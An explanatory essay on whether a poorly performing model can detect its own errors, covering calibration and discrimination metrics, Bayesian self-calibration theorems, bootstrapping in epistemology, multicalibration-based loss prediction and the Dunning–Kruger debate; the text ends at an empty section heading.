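# Can a model that performs poorly reliably detect its own errors?

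## What does it mean for a model to detect its own errors?

Most machine-learning models take an input, such as a photograph or a question, and produce both an answer and some estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. The estimate may be a probability computed inside the model or a percentage written next to the answer. Any such estimate counts as self-assessment. A hospital can use it to pass low-confidence diagnoses to a doctor, and a car can rely more on its other sensors when its pedestrian-detection network gives an uncertain reading.

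Such procedures are only as good as the estimate, which may be unreliable because it usually comes from the same model, fitted to the same data, as the answer. A gap in that data that leads to a wrong answer may also make the model confident in it. The question is whether a model that performs poorly at a task can still reliably detect its own errors at that task.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five practical research problems about accidents, the last of which concerns systems that meet data unlike their training data. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does very badly on noisy ones, yet often remains highly confident in its wrong transcriptions. Some of the paper's authors had seen this happen in systems they trained. More generally, Amodei, Olah and colleagues warn that a system under such conditions may perform poorly and also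 "wrongly assume" that it performs well. They therefore want a model that often performs well on new data and "knows when it is performing badly", so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help.

The second demand matters most when a model fails to meet the first. One proposed test is to build a speech system that gives well-calibrated results, "if not necessarily good results", on noisy and accented speech. The proposal assumes, without showing, that a model can assess itself well while performing badly. "Knows" is also too vague to test, so researchers have replaced it with several measurable properties, and a model can have one of them and lack another.

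### Where a confidence score comes from

Confidence is a score attached to an answer that should rise with the chance that the answer is right. In a classifier, a model that picks one label out of a fixed list, it normally comes from the softmax function. The network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label $k$, and softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The largest of them is the confidence:

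$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a model's raw scores for "cat", "dog" and "fox" are 4, 2 and 1. Softmax converts these to 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the model answers "cat" with confidence 0.84. Softmax doesn't guarantee that 0.84 is the true chance of the answer being right, so we have to measure whether it is close.

Language models, which generate text piece by piece (each piece is a token), offer more choices. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish at least three. One can multiply the probabilities the model assigned to each token $y_t$ of its answer, given the prompt $x$ and the tokens before it:

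$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One way to measure a model's confidence in an answer is to multiply the probabilities it assigned to each token. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 scores 0.72. Because this product is low for long answers, researchers often take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which gives 0.85 here. One can also prompt the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or infer it from hedging, expressions of doubt and refusals to answer.

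A stated percentage such as "Confidence: 80%" is itself a string of generated tokens, as *ConfTuner* (2025) points out, and ordinary training does not explicitly teach a model to make that string match its chance of being right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the other way round. Studies comparing the two have reached different conclusions about which is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the result can depend on how the comparison is measured, even when the answers stay the same. A language model's confidence is therefore not one quantity, and a result about one signal may not hold for another.

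### Scoring the scores

A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with actual frequency. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 out of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8 should turn out correct. Formally, for every value $p$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \hat p = p) = p$$

No finite test set can check this at every $p$, so researchers sort answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin $B_m$ with the accuracy there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap over all $n$ answers, with each bin weighted by its size:

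$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

If a model answers 50 questions at confidence 0.9 and gets 40 right, then answers another 50 at confidence 0.5 and gets 30 right, its accuracy is 80% in the first group and 60% in the second. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.1 in each group, so the ECE is 0.1. Across all 100 answers, however, average confidence is 0.7 and accuracy is 70%, because overconfidence in the first group cancels underconfidence in the second. ECE uses the gap within each group because a model can show no overconfidence overall (average confidence above average accuracy) and still be miscalibrated.

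Calibration leaves open whether the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. That property is discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple reading. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counted as half:

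$$\text{AUROC} = P(\hat p_{\text{right}} > \hat p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\hat p_{\text{right}} = \hat p_{\text{wrong}})$$

In the example, 40 of the 70 right answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones have a confidence of 0.9. A randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 38% of the time and the same confidence 48% of the time. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is about 0.62. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

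What discrimination buys in practice is selective prediction: the model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise abstains. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{\hat p \ge \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{\hat p \ge \tau \text{ and wrong}\}}{\#\{\hat p \ge \tau\}}$$

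Moving the threshold $\tau$ traces out a risk-coverage curve. At $\tau = 0.5$, the example model answers every question and gets 30% wrong. At $\tau = 0.9$, it answers half the questions and gets 20% of those wrong. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) show that a model with overall accuracy $a$ can at best be flawless at every coverage up to $a$, and that at a higher coverage $c$ its accuracy cannot exceed $a/c$. With a perfect ordering, the example model could therefore answer 70 of the 100 questions without error. Even a model that is right only 20% of the time could in principle answer just that fifth of its inputs and never err.

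Recalibration adjusts a trained model's confidence with the help of labelled examples, meaning examples whose true answers are known, and without retraining. The best-known method is the temperature scaling that Guo and colleagues introduced for this purpose. It divides every raw score by one number $T$, chosen to fit the labelled examples as well as possible:

$$\hat q = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

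With $T = 2$, the confidence in "cat" drops from 0.84 to 0.63, but "cat" remains the top label, so accuracy does not change. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, this crude method cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. It does much less for discrimination because, as Rabanser and Papernot argue, rescaling rarely changes the order of the scores. In the 100-question example, relabeling every 0.9 as 0.8 and every 0.5 as 0.6 would reduce ECE to zero but leave AUROC at 0.62.

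### A strong model that flags nothing and a weak one that flags everything

The measures can diverge widely, as in an example from *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a study of 523 image classifiers. Two imaginary models predict whether a stock will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95, including the wrong ones. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is always 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong.

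| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Average confidence | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.4 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Largest coverage with no errors | 0 | 40% |

Model A has a perfect ECE because its one confidence value equals its accuracy, but that value doesn't help an investor tell good predictions from bad. Model B has a terrible ECE because everything it marks 0.6 is right and everything it marks 0.4 is wrong, so both groups are off by 0.4. An investor who acts only on the predictions marked 0.6 still never loses. Only B detects its errors, even though its accuracy is 55 percentage points lower than A's.

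Several popular scores reward accuracy as well as self-assessment, so a model can score better on them simply by being right more often. The Brier score, which averages the squared distance between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, is 0.096 for A and 0.54 for B, and lower is better. Negative log-likelihood, which penalises a model for giving the true outcome a low probability, also favours A, as does the area under the risk-coverage curve. AUROC is not the right measure for every purpose, though. Galil and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster that cannot abstain. Its users need probabilities they can take at face value, so ECE or the Brier score is more useful to them.

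The example proves that a model can perform poorly and still detect its errors perfectly, but it is not evidence that any real model with 40% accuracy behaves like B. Users would also need labelled data to interpret B's signal, even though the signal is perfect. An investor who sees a prediction marked 0.6 has no reason to treat it as certain, and would have to check past predictions against the market to discover that it is.

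A model very like model A is easy to build. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured a widely used image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 labelled images, then replaced its confidence on every other image with that accuracy. Accuracy stayed at 85.14%, and ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%. Temperature scaling, a genuine attempt at calibration, reduced ECE only to 2.59%. Many papers on calibration report accuracy and ECE, and the replacement looks very successful on both, even though it removes all the information in the confidence scores about which answers are wrong.

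After recalibration, a language model's stated confidence can be well calibrated and still barely distinguish its correct answers from its errors. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined four models whose stated confidence had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.27. Recalibration reduced this to between 0.005 and 0.032, close to perfect. The AUROC of the same signal was between 0.53 and 0.60, not far above guessing, and no order-preserving recalibration could raise it.

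Training can also improve calibration without improving discrimination. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the language model Qwen3-8B with a reward of $z - (c - z)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. ECE went down but AUROC did not go up, even though the reward penalises each confident error. Before training, the model mostly stated a few high confidence values, whether its answer was right or wrong, and it rarely produced a low value that the reward could reinforce. Training mostly shifted probability among the values already in use until average confidence roughly matched accuracy.

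### The same model on different data

Every number so far applies to data from a particular source. Guo and colleagues state that their methods assume the examples used to train, recalibrate and test the model all come from the same distribution. An ECE of 1.26% on CIFAR-100 therefore describes the model's calibration on similar images, and by itself is not enough to predict its calibration on photographs from another camera.

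Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. Amodei and colleagues write $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p^*$ for the new one. Some shifts change only the inputs $x$, while the right answer $y$ for any given input stays as it was:

$$p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x), \qquad p_0(x) \ne p^*(x)$$

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct output for a given input does not. This describes a speech recogniser trained in a studio and then used in a busy street reasonably well, since the correct transcription of a given sound mostly stays the same. It doesn't describe a stock market in which a signal that used to precede gains starts to precede losses. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate-shift assumption very strong, and also untestable because testing it would require the correct answers, which are missing in use.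 They regard this as a particular problem for safety, since a system that relies on the assumption could fail silently.

Under distribution shift, detecting errors can also mean estimating the model's accuracy on new data before anyone has labelled it, which neither ECE nor AUROC measures. Amodei and colleagues call this unsupervised risk estimation and observe that it may remain possible even where accurate prediction is hopeless, because the estimator then only has to report a high error rate. The estimate is one number for a whole batch of data, so the model does not have to identify which answers are wrong.

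The stock-market models show that a model can also have this ability without being able to flag errors, and the reverse. On familiar data, model A's average confidence matches its accuracy exactly, though it flags no errors. If the market changes and A's accuracy falls to 60% while its confidence stays at 0.95, its estimate is 35 points too high. Suppose the same change reduces B's accuracy to 10%, but B still marks its correct predictions 0.6 and its wrong ones 0.4. Its AUROC is still 1, so it still flags every error, but its average confidence is 0.42, which overstates its accuracy by 32 points. An investor could calculate B's true accuracy from the share of predictions marked 0.6, but only if she already knew that 0.6 marked correct predictions and had reason to think it still did.

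Wang and colleagues measured a partial failure of this kind in their trained model. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. Anyone who judged the model's accuracy by its confidence would have underestimated the drop.

A model's self-assessment can be reliable in three senses: its confidence is right on average (calibration), it flags individual errors, or it can be used to estimate overall accuracy on new data. Nobody can check a claim of reliability that doesn't specify the sense and the data. Developers seldom report even calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports give results on dozens of benchmarks, but the researchers found no calibration figure in any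 of them, although the earlier GPT-4 report had included one. They describe the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

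## Can a predictor judge its own reliability by its own lights?

Without calibration figures or labelled data, a user can judge a predictor's reliability only from its own probabilities. Those probabilities imply an estimate of how reliable they are. For example, a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days expects rain on about 70 of them. Statisticians showed in the 1980s that such an expectation is weak evidence of reliability.

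### A forecaster who cannot expect to be miscalibrated

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid considers a forecaster who each day states the probability of rain the next day, knowing how all his earlier forecasts turned out. He is coherent, meaning that his probabilities obey the laws of probability. He starts with one distribution $\Pi$ over all possible sequences of weather and conditions it on what he observes. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde Y_i$ be the forecast he made the day before.

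Now choose a set of test days by any rule that uses only information available the day before. Among the test days up to day $k$, let $p_k$ be the share with rain and $\bar Y_k$ the average forecast. Dawid proves that if the test set never runs out of days, then

$$\Pi\bigl(p_k - \bar Y_k \to 0\bigr) = 1$$

If the test set is all days with a forecast close to 30%, the forecaster is certain that about 30% of them will be wet in the long run. The test set could also be all Sundays, or all days that follow rain.

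The proof starts from the definition of a forecast $\tilde Y_i$ as the forecaster's expected value for $Y_i$ given everything he knows. He therefore expects each error $Y_i - \tilde Y_i$ to average zero, whatever has happened before. To him the errors look like winnings from a series of fair bets, which mathematicians call a martingale. Dawid divides the error on the $n$th test day by $n$ and shows that the variance of the running total of these scaled errors stays below about 0.41. A martingale with bounded variance converges to a finite value, and a standard lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors goes to zero.

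Every expectation in this proof is the forecaster's own, and the proof doesn't depend on the actual weather. In a comment on Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane points out that someone who is sure it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered day is coherent. By the theorem, that person is also certain of being calibrated.

A coherent forecaster stays certain that he is calibrated even when the evidence is against him. Suppose that each day he names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding, and that the maximum exceeds it on 80% of days. To be coherent, he must treat these results as independent tosses of a fair coin, so even a very long run of them does not change his 50% for tomorrow. He must, in Dawid's words, "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated". Dawid concludes that it is also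 incoherent for him to recalibrate sequential forecasts. If it rained on only 20% of the days when he gave rain a 30% chance, he cannot justify changing his next 30% to 20% on the basis of that record, because he had already considered it when he arrived at 30%.

Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, reviewed the theorems and found that a coherent assessor who learns each outcome before predicting the next always expects to be calibrated. Without that feedback, the assessor expects to be calibrated only on events they regard as independent.

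Dawid sees his theorem as a problem for the theory of coherence. No realistic forecaster is sure of his own calibration, yet coherence requires him to give miscalibration a probability of zero, and Dawid thinks nobody should give zero to something that could happen. He sees no such problem with a constructed statistical system, such as a program for medical diagnosis, because its users apply it tentatively and modify or discard it when its predictions conflict with the results. He advises forecasters to treat their own probabilities the same way, though he admits that this is incoherent and that nothing guarantees better calibration afterwards.

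A stricter subjectivist can refuse the advice. *The calibration question* proposes a definition of calibration under which every coherent set of opinions is well calibrated, and it allows a forecaster to attribute some bad results to luck, balanced against a sense of his own ignorance. But calibration defined this way no longer helps anyone choose between a good forecaster and Kadane's odd-and-even one.

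### Weather that defeats any forecaster

Dawid left open whether some coherent distribution might be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none can be. For any forecasting rule, the real chance of rain could be $f(x)$ whenever the rule gives rain a probability $x$, where $f(x)$ never equals $x$. Among days with a forecast of $x$, the share with rain then approaches $f(x)$ instead of $x$. Belot, in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013), gives a simpler version in which it snows exactly when the forecast chance of snow is below 50%, so it snows on every day with a 30% forecast and never on a day with an 80% forecast.

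Real weather does not respond to forecasts, so the dispute shifted to how many sequences cause this kind of failure. The statistician Mark Schervish showed that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many sequences. Belot reports that Dawid replied that the sequences on which no computable system is calibrated are still sparse, because every computable Bayesian forecaster assigns the set of them a probability of zero. Dawid was therefore using the forecasters' own probabilities to judge how common their failures are.

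Belot compares the sizes of sets of sequences using a notion from topology that can be explained as a game. Two players build an infinite sequence of snowy and clear days by taking turns to add a finite run of days. One wants the forecaster to be calibrated in the long run, and the other, the spoiler, wants to prevent it. On each of her turns, the spoiler adds a snowy day whenever the forecast chance of snow is below 50% and a clear day otherwise. She stops once the average error exceeds 0.25 on either the days with forecasts below 50% or the remaining days. She can do this infinitely often, so the average errors never both settle at zero, and she wins however her opponent plays. In topology, this makes the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated negligible and the others typical. "Typical" in this sense is not a probability, so the result does not show that a forecaster will probably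 fail on real data.

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013; "orgulity" is an old word for pride) sharpens the complaint about certainty. It considers priors for deciding, from digits revealed one at a time, whether an endless binary sequence is periodic. Every prior has a failure set, the sequences on which it never settles on the truth, and every finite string of digits begins some sequence in that set. Belot shows how to repair a prior with a countable failure set so that it succeeds on all of those sequences, but the repaired prior fails on infinitely many others. A sensible person might adopt the best prior she can find and still think it could fail, but coherence forbids this because every prior gives its own failure set a probability of zero.

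Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, replies that most of the worry goes away if we consider learning from a large but finite number of observations. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts Belot's argument against Bayesians who assign an exact probability to everything, but finds that it does not extend neatly to those who allow imprecise probabilities. Both replies concern whether the forecaster's certainty is irrational. But even rational certainty is not evidence of reliability, because a hopeless forecaster would be just as certain.

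### A gauge checked against its own readings

Philosophers have found the same difficulty in everyday knowledge. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) discusses attempts to show that sense perception is reliable. Someone might list many occasions on which she seemed to see a cup and there was a cup, and conclude that her sight can be trusted. But she knows that the cups were there only because she saw them. This differs from ordinary circularity because the conclusion is not among the premises. Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion if sight is in fact reliable. However, a crystal-ball gazer could argue the same way for crystal balls, so the argument can't help someone who doesn't yet know which source to trust.

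Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) describes a driver who believes her fuel gauge without knowing whether it works. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings she infers that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, roughly the view that a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to be good, reliabilism seems to imply that the driver gains knowledge at every step, even though her check is worthless.

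Stewart Cohen (2002), in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, argued that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. But if we must know that a source is reliable first, it is hard to see how anyone could begin, since checking one source requires another.

One reply, which Michael Titelbaum developed in 2010, is that bootstrapping is a "no-lose" investigation: it could not have produced an unfavourable result, so a favourable one supports nothing. This is easy to state in probabilities. Let $R$ mean that the gauge is reliable and $A$ that all its readings agree with the driver's beliefs about the tank. By Bayes' theorem,

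$$\frac{P(R \mid A)}{P(\text{not } R \mid A)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not } R)} \times \frac{P(A \mid R)}{P(A \mid \text{not } R)}$$

The driver takes her beliefs from the gauge, so $A$ is certain whether or not the gauge works. The last fraction is therefore 1, and her odds don't change. If she measured the fuel with a dipstick instead, a bad gauge would often disagree with it, so agreement would be evidence that the gauge works.

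The same check is easy to run on a classifier by mistake. A classifier scored against its own answers is 100% accurate, and one scored against labels drawn at random from its stated probabilities is perfectly calibrated, apart from sampling noise. Dawid's forecaster scores himself the second way in his head when he works out how calibrated he expects to be.

Sherrilyn Roush (2009), in *Second Guessing*, gave a rule for correcting one's confidence that does use outside information. Suppose a witness is 95% sure that she has identified the right man, and then learns that witnesses in similar conditions who were 95% sure were right only 70% of the time. Roush holds that she should lower her confidence to 70%. If $P$ is the witness's confidence and PR the objective probability that a claim is true given that she holds it with a certain confidence, the rule is

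$$P\bigl(q \mid P(q)=x \text{ and } \mathrm{PR}(q \mid P(q)=x)=y\bigr) = y$$

Roush's rule treats the witness's own confidence as evidence, like an instrument reading. It doesn't refute Dawid, whose forecaster believed he had already taken his whole record into account. A person who applies the rule concedes that her initial confidence left something out, and there is good reason to think the same of most people and all trained classifiers. The correction is only as good as the record, which must contain real outcomes from similar cases. If the record is sorted by confidence alone, it can't distinguish between two answers she gave with equal confidence.

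### Beating a model's estimate of its own loss

More detailed records can separate such answers, and a theorem shows exactly when. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, in *When Does a Predictor Know Its Own Loss?* (2025), study models that give a probability $p$ to the answer "yes". A loss is a penalty for a prediction once the outcome is known; the simplest is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's probabilities imply an expected loss. A prediction of 0.9 implies a 10% chance of error, and so does a prediction of 0.1, for which the model answers "no". The question is when a separate loss predictor, trained on labelled examples of the model's successes and failures, can do better than this self-estimate. Gollakota and colleagues define the loss predictor's advantage as the amount by which it reduces the mean squared error in predicting the loss:

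$$\text{advantage} = E\bigl[(\text{loss} - \text{self-estimate})^2\bigr] - E\bigl[(\text{loss} - \text{loss predictor})^2\bigr]$$

The answer depends on multicalibration, a property that researchers first introduced to study fairness between groups. A model is multicalibrated if its probabilities agree with actual frequencies within each of many subgroups as well as overall. Formally, choose a collection $\mathcal C$ of test functions $c$, each of which gives every case a weight between $-1$ and 1 and so can pick out a subgroup. With $y = 1$ for "yes" and 0 for "no", the multicalibration error is the largest weighted gap that any of them finds:

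$$\text{MCE} = \max_{c \in \mathcal C} \bigl|E[(y - p)\,c]\bigr|$$

Suppose a lender's model gives each of 100 applicants a 0.7 chance of repaying a loan. Half are salaried, and 90% of those repay. The other half are self-employed, and 50% of those repay. The model is calibrated, since 70% repay overall, but it is not multicalibrated, because 0.7 is too low for the salaried applicants and too high for the self-employed. The model predicts that everyone will repay, with an implied error rate of 30%. A loss predictor that can see each applicant's employment would estimate an error rate of 10% for salaried applicants and 50% for the self-employed. Its advantage over the model's own estimate is 0.04. It can also distinguish answers that are more likely to be wrong, which the model cannot do because it gives every answer the same error rate. Ranking the answers by the loss predictor's estimates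 raises AUROC from 0.5 to about 0.74.

The equivalence comes from a short identity. When the model answers "yes", it makes an error if $y = 0$, so

$$\text{error} - \text{implied error} = (1 - y) - (1 - p) = -(y - p)$$

When the model answers "no", the sign is positive. The difference between the loss and the self-estimate therefore equals, up to sign, the difference between the outcome and the model's probability. Anything that helps predict one difference helps predict the other.

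Both directions of the theorem follow. If a loss predictor beats the self-estimate, the places where the two differ identify cases in which the model's probabilities are wrong, and an advantage of $\alpha$ guarantees a multicalibration violation of at least $\alpha/2$. An auditor who finds a violation can also shift the self-estimate to match it. In the lender's case, weights of 1 for salaried and $-1$ for self-employed applicants reveal a violation of 0.2. Lowering the implied error rate by 0.2 for salaried applicants and raising it by the same amount for self-employed applicants gives exactly the better loss predictor. In general, a violation of $\beta$ in this sign-adjusted form yields an advantage of at least $\beta^2$, which here is 0.04.

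Other losses multiply the gap $y - p$ by a factor that depends on $p$, and the theorem doesn't rule out miscalibration where that factor is zero. For squared loss, $(y-p)^2$, the factor is $1 - 2p$, which is zero at $p = 0.5$. A model that always predicts 0.5 has a squared loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so its self-estimate is perfect even if the true answer is always "yes". A model can therefore estimate its own loss accurately without being calibrated, but auditors can avoid this problem by using several losses whose factors are zero at different values of $p$.

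To test whether the relation holds in practice, Gollakota and colleagues trained six kinds of model on two public datasets, one about credit default and one about bank marketing. They measured calibration error in 13 subgroups of the first and 15 of the second, and took the error in the worst subgroup as the multicalibration error. They then trained four kinds of loss predictor on the models' squared losses. The higher a model's multicalibration error, the more the loss predictors improved on its self-estimate. Decision trees, support vector machines and naive Bayes classifiers were poorly calibrated, and for these the loss predictors did best on the worst-calibrated subgroups. For logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks, they barely improved on the self-estimate in any subgroup. Both datasets are small yes-or-no tasks with a handful of columns, so the experiments confirm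 the theory but don't show how often a loss predictor would improve on a large model's self-estimate.

Some networks have a second output trained to predict the errors of the first. The theorem implies that if this second output adds little, the main output's own probabilities would have done nearly as well. If it adds a lot, the main output's probabilities omit usable information, and developers could correct them. In the lender's case, the corrected model would assign a repayment probability of 0.9 to salaried applicants and 0.5 to self-employed applicants. If it still predicts repayment for everyone, its accuracy stays at 70%, but its implied error rates are now right for both groups.

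Low accuracy alone does not mean that a loss predictor can beat a model's own estimate of its loss. If the inputs contain no information about the outcome, the model can do no better than predict the overall frequency for every case. It will often be wrong, but its errors cannot be identified from those inputs, and no assessor with the same inputs can estimate its loss better than it does. Rabanser and Papernot apply the equivalence to selective prediction and argue that the distance from a perfect ordering depends on how well the model's mistakes can be forecast.

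New information can make a model's errors detectable. Gollakota and colleagues describe a hospital that uses a model trained elsewhere to screen X-rays. Even if nobody could improve the model's probabilities using the images alone, simple patterns in the hospital's patient histories and doctors' observations may reveal where the model goes wrong. Features from a different, more powerful model can serve the same purpose.

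### Does a second assessor start a regress?

A loss predictor is itself a predictor, so someone may ask for another predictor to assess it. David Hume raised a similar worry in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that we must correct each judgement by judging how reliable we are, that we must then correct this second judgement in the same way, and that the repeated doubts would leave nothing of our original confidence.

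For a fixed set of tests, the corrections eventually end. Suppose auditors with plenty of labelled data correct the model's probabilities each time they find a multicalibration violation of at least $\beta$. Each correction can reduce the mean squared error of the probabilities by at least $\beta^2$. That error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so the auditors can make at most $1/\beta^2$ such corrections, or 100 if $\beta$ is 0.1. After the last one, no test in the set finds a violation that large. Corrections from outcomes can also raise confidence, as they do for the salaried applicants, whereas Hume's doubts only lowered it.

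Labels also allow a direct check of a model or an assessor, however many assessors came before it. If it gets 900 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases right, its estimated accuracy on such cases is 90%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. An assessor trained on other models' answers still needs this check, and methods that estimate accuracy without labels must rely on an assumption instead.

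Labels can also be wrong, and using them means trusting the people and instruments that produced them. They are useful because they can differ from the model's answers. They lose much of that value if the people who supply them see the model's answer first and tend to accept it. Checking against labels also covers only cases like those in the labelled sample and only the subgroups that somebody thought to test. For example, a lender that never records employment can't detect that a model calibrated across all borrowers is miscalibrated for unemployed ones.

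## Does the skill that prevents errors also limit noticing them?

A lender that never records borrowers' employment makes worse predictions about repayment than it could, and without that information it also can't tell which predictions are likely to be wrong. Psychologists have made a similar argument about human skill, and it is the best-known reason to expect poor performers to judge their own performance poorly.

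### Unskilled and unaware

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the skills people need to do well in a field are often the same ones they need to judge how well they have done. In their example, people need to know the rules of grammar both to write a correct sentence and to recognise an incorrect one. Someone without that knowledge makes more mistakes and is less likely to notice them.

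In one of their studies, 45 Cornell University students took a 20-question test of logical reasoning, then estimated their score and their rank among their classmates. The lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters gave these averages:

| | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rank (percentile) | 12 | 86 |
| Estimated rank (percentile) | 62 | 68 |
| Actual score out of 20 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
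| Estimated score out of 20 | 14.2 | 14.0 |

Two more studies had similar results. In one, 84 students took a grammar test, and the lowest quarter ranked at the 10th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 61st. In the other, Kruger and Dunning compared 65 students' ratings of jokes with those of professional comedians, and the lowest quarter ranked at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 58th. However, according to an article in Scientific American, comparing ranks greatly exaggerates the overestimate. In the logic test, the lowest quarter overestimated their rank by 50 percentile points but their score by only 4.6 questions out of 20.

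The estimated scores in the table hardly depend on performance. If everyone guesses about 14, the people with the lowest scores will overestimate the most, regardless of how well they can perceive their own errors. Krueger and Mueller (2002) argued that regression to the mean and people's tendency to think they are better than average could together produce the whole pattern. Regression occurs because self-estimates are only loosely related to scores, so people with extreme scores tend to give estimates closer to the average.

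Suppose every student in the logic study followed the same rule:

$$\text{estimated rank} = 61 + 0.1 \times (\text{actual rank} - 50)$$

The 61 is the average estimate in the study. The rule gives 57 for the lowest quarter and 65 for the highest, so the lowest quarter overestimates by 45 points and the highest underestimates by 21. The actual errors were 50 and 18 points. Kruger and Dunning argued that regression alone would make the errors at both ends about equal, but adding a general upward bias makes them unequal. The rule makes every estimate equally insensitive to performance, so the table can't show that weak students have less insight than strong ones.

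Other evidence from the same paper does not depend on self-estimates. Kruger and Dunning invited the lowest and highest quarters of the grammar study back to mark five classmates' tests. The weak students' marks had an average correlation of 0.37 with the true scores, against 0.66 for the strong students. Afterwards the strong students raised their estimates of their own rank, while the weak students did not lower theirs. This supports the claim that marking takes the same skill as answering, but the result may have been too easy to get, because a student who marks a test by comparing it with the answers she would have given is in effect taking the test again. If she marks her own paper this way, she finds no mistakes, because she is comparing her answers with themselves.

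In the last study, 140 students solved ten logic problems. A random half then received a short training packet on how to solve such problems, and all of them marked each of their earlier answers as right or wrong. Kruger and Dunning report that training helped participants recognise the limits of their ability. Random assignment makes this better evidence that skill causes insight. But people who have just learned the right method would be expected to find their old mistakes, and the result leaves open whether something other than the method would also have helped.

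Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) looked for other signs of poor insight among low scorers in a general community sample. If low scorers had less insight, their self-estimates should scatter more widely around the overall trend, and the trend should curve. They found much less support for the effect than Kruger and Dunning had.

The most detailed test so far is *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021). Kruger and Dunning had already re-analysed their data, and a later study they both worked on had corrected for measurement error and still favoured their explanation. Jansen and colleagues accept that the effect is not just a statistical artefact, but point out that reasonable people could produce a similar pattern. People who expect to do fairly well and combine that expectation with uncertain evidence from the test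 will overestimate a low score and underestimate a high one.

In their model, each person judges every answer right or wrong and makes a mistake in that judgement with probability $\varepsilon$. One version gives everyone the same $\varepsilon$. The other lets it fall as the score rises, as Kruger and Dunning's argument requires:

$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_0 - \alpha \times (\text{share of questions answered correctly})$$

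Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar study with 3,515 people and the logic study with 3,543, and the second version fitted better both times. In grammar the best-fitting $\varepsilon$ fell from 0.45 at a score of zero to 0.35 at a perfect score, and in logic it fell from 0.5, which is guessing, to 0.35, so even the best performers had limited insight. The statistical evidence for a link between skill and insight is strong, but the link is weak, since letting $\varepsilon$ vary reduced the squared error of the fit by only about 1% in grammar and 1.6% in logic. Few participants had the extreme scores at which the two versions differ most. Participants also did not judge their answers one by one, so $\varepsilon$ had to be inferred from the shape of a curve.

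### One noisy reading for the answer and the confidence

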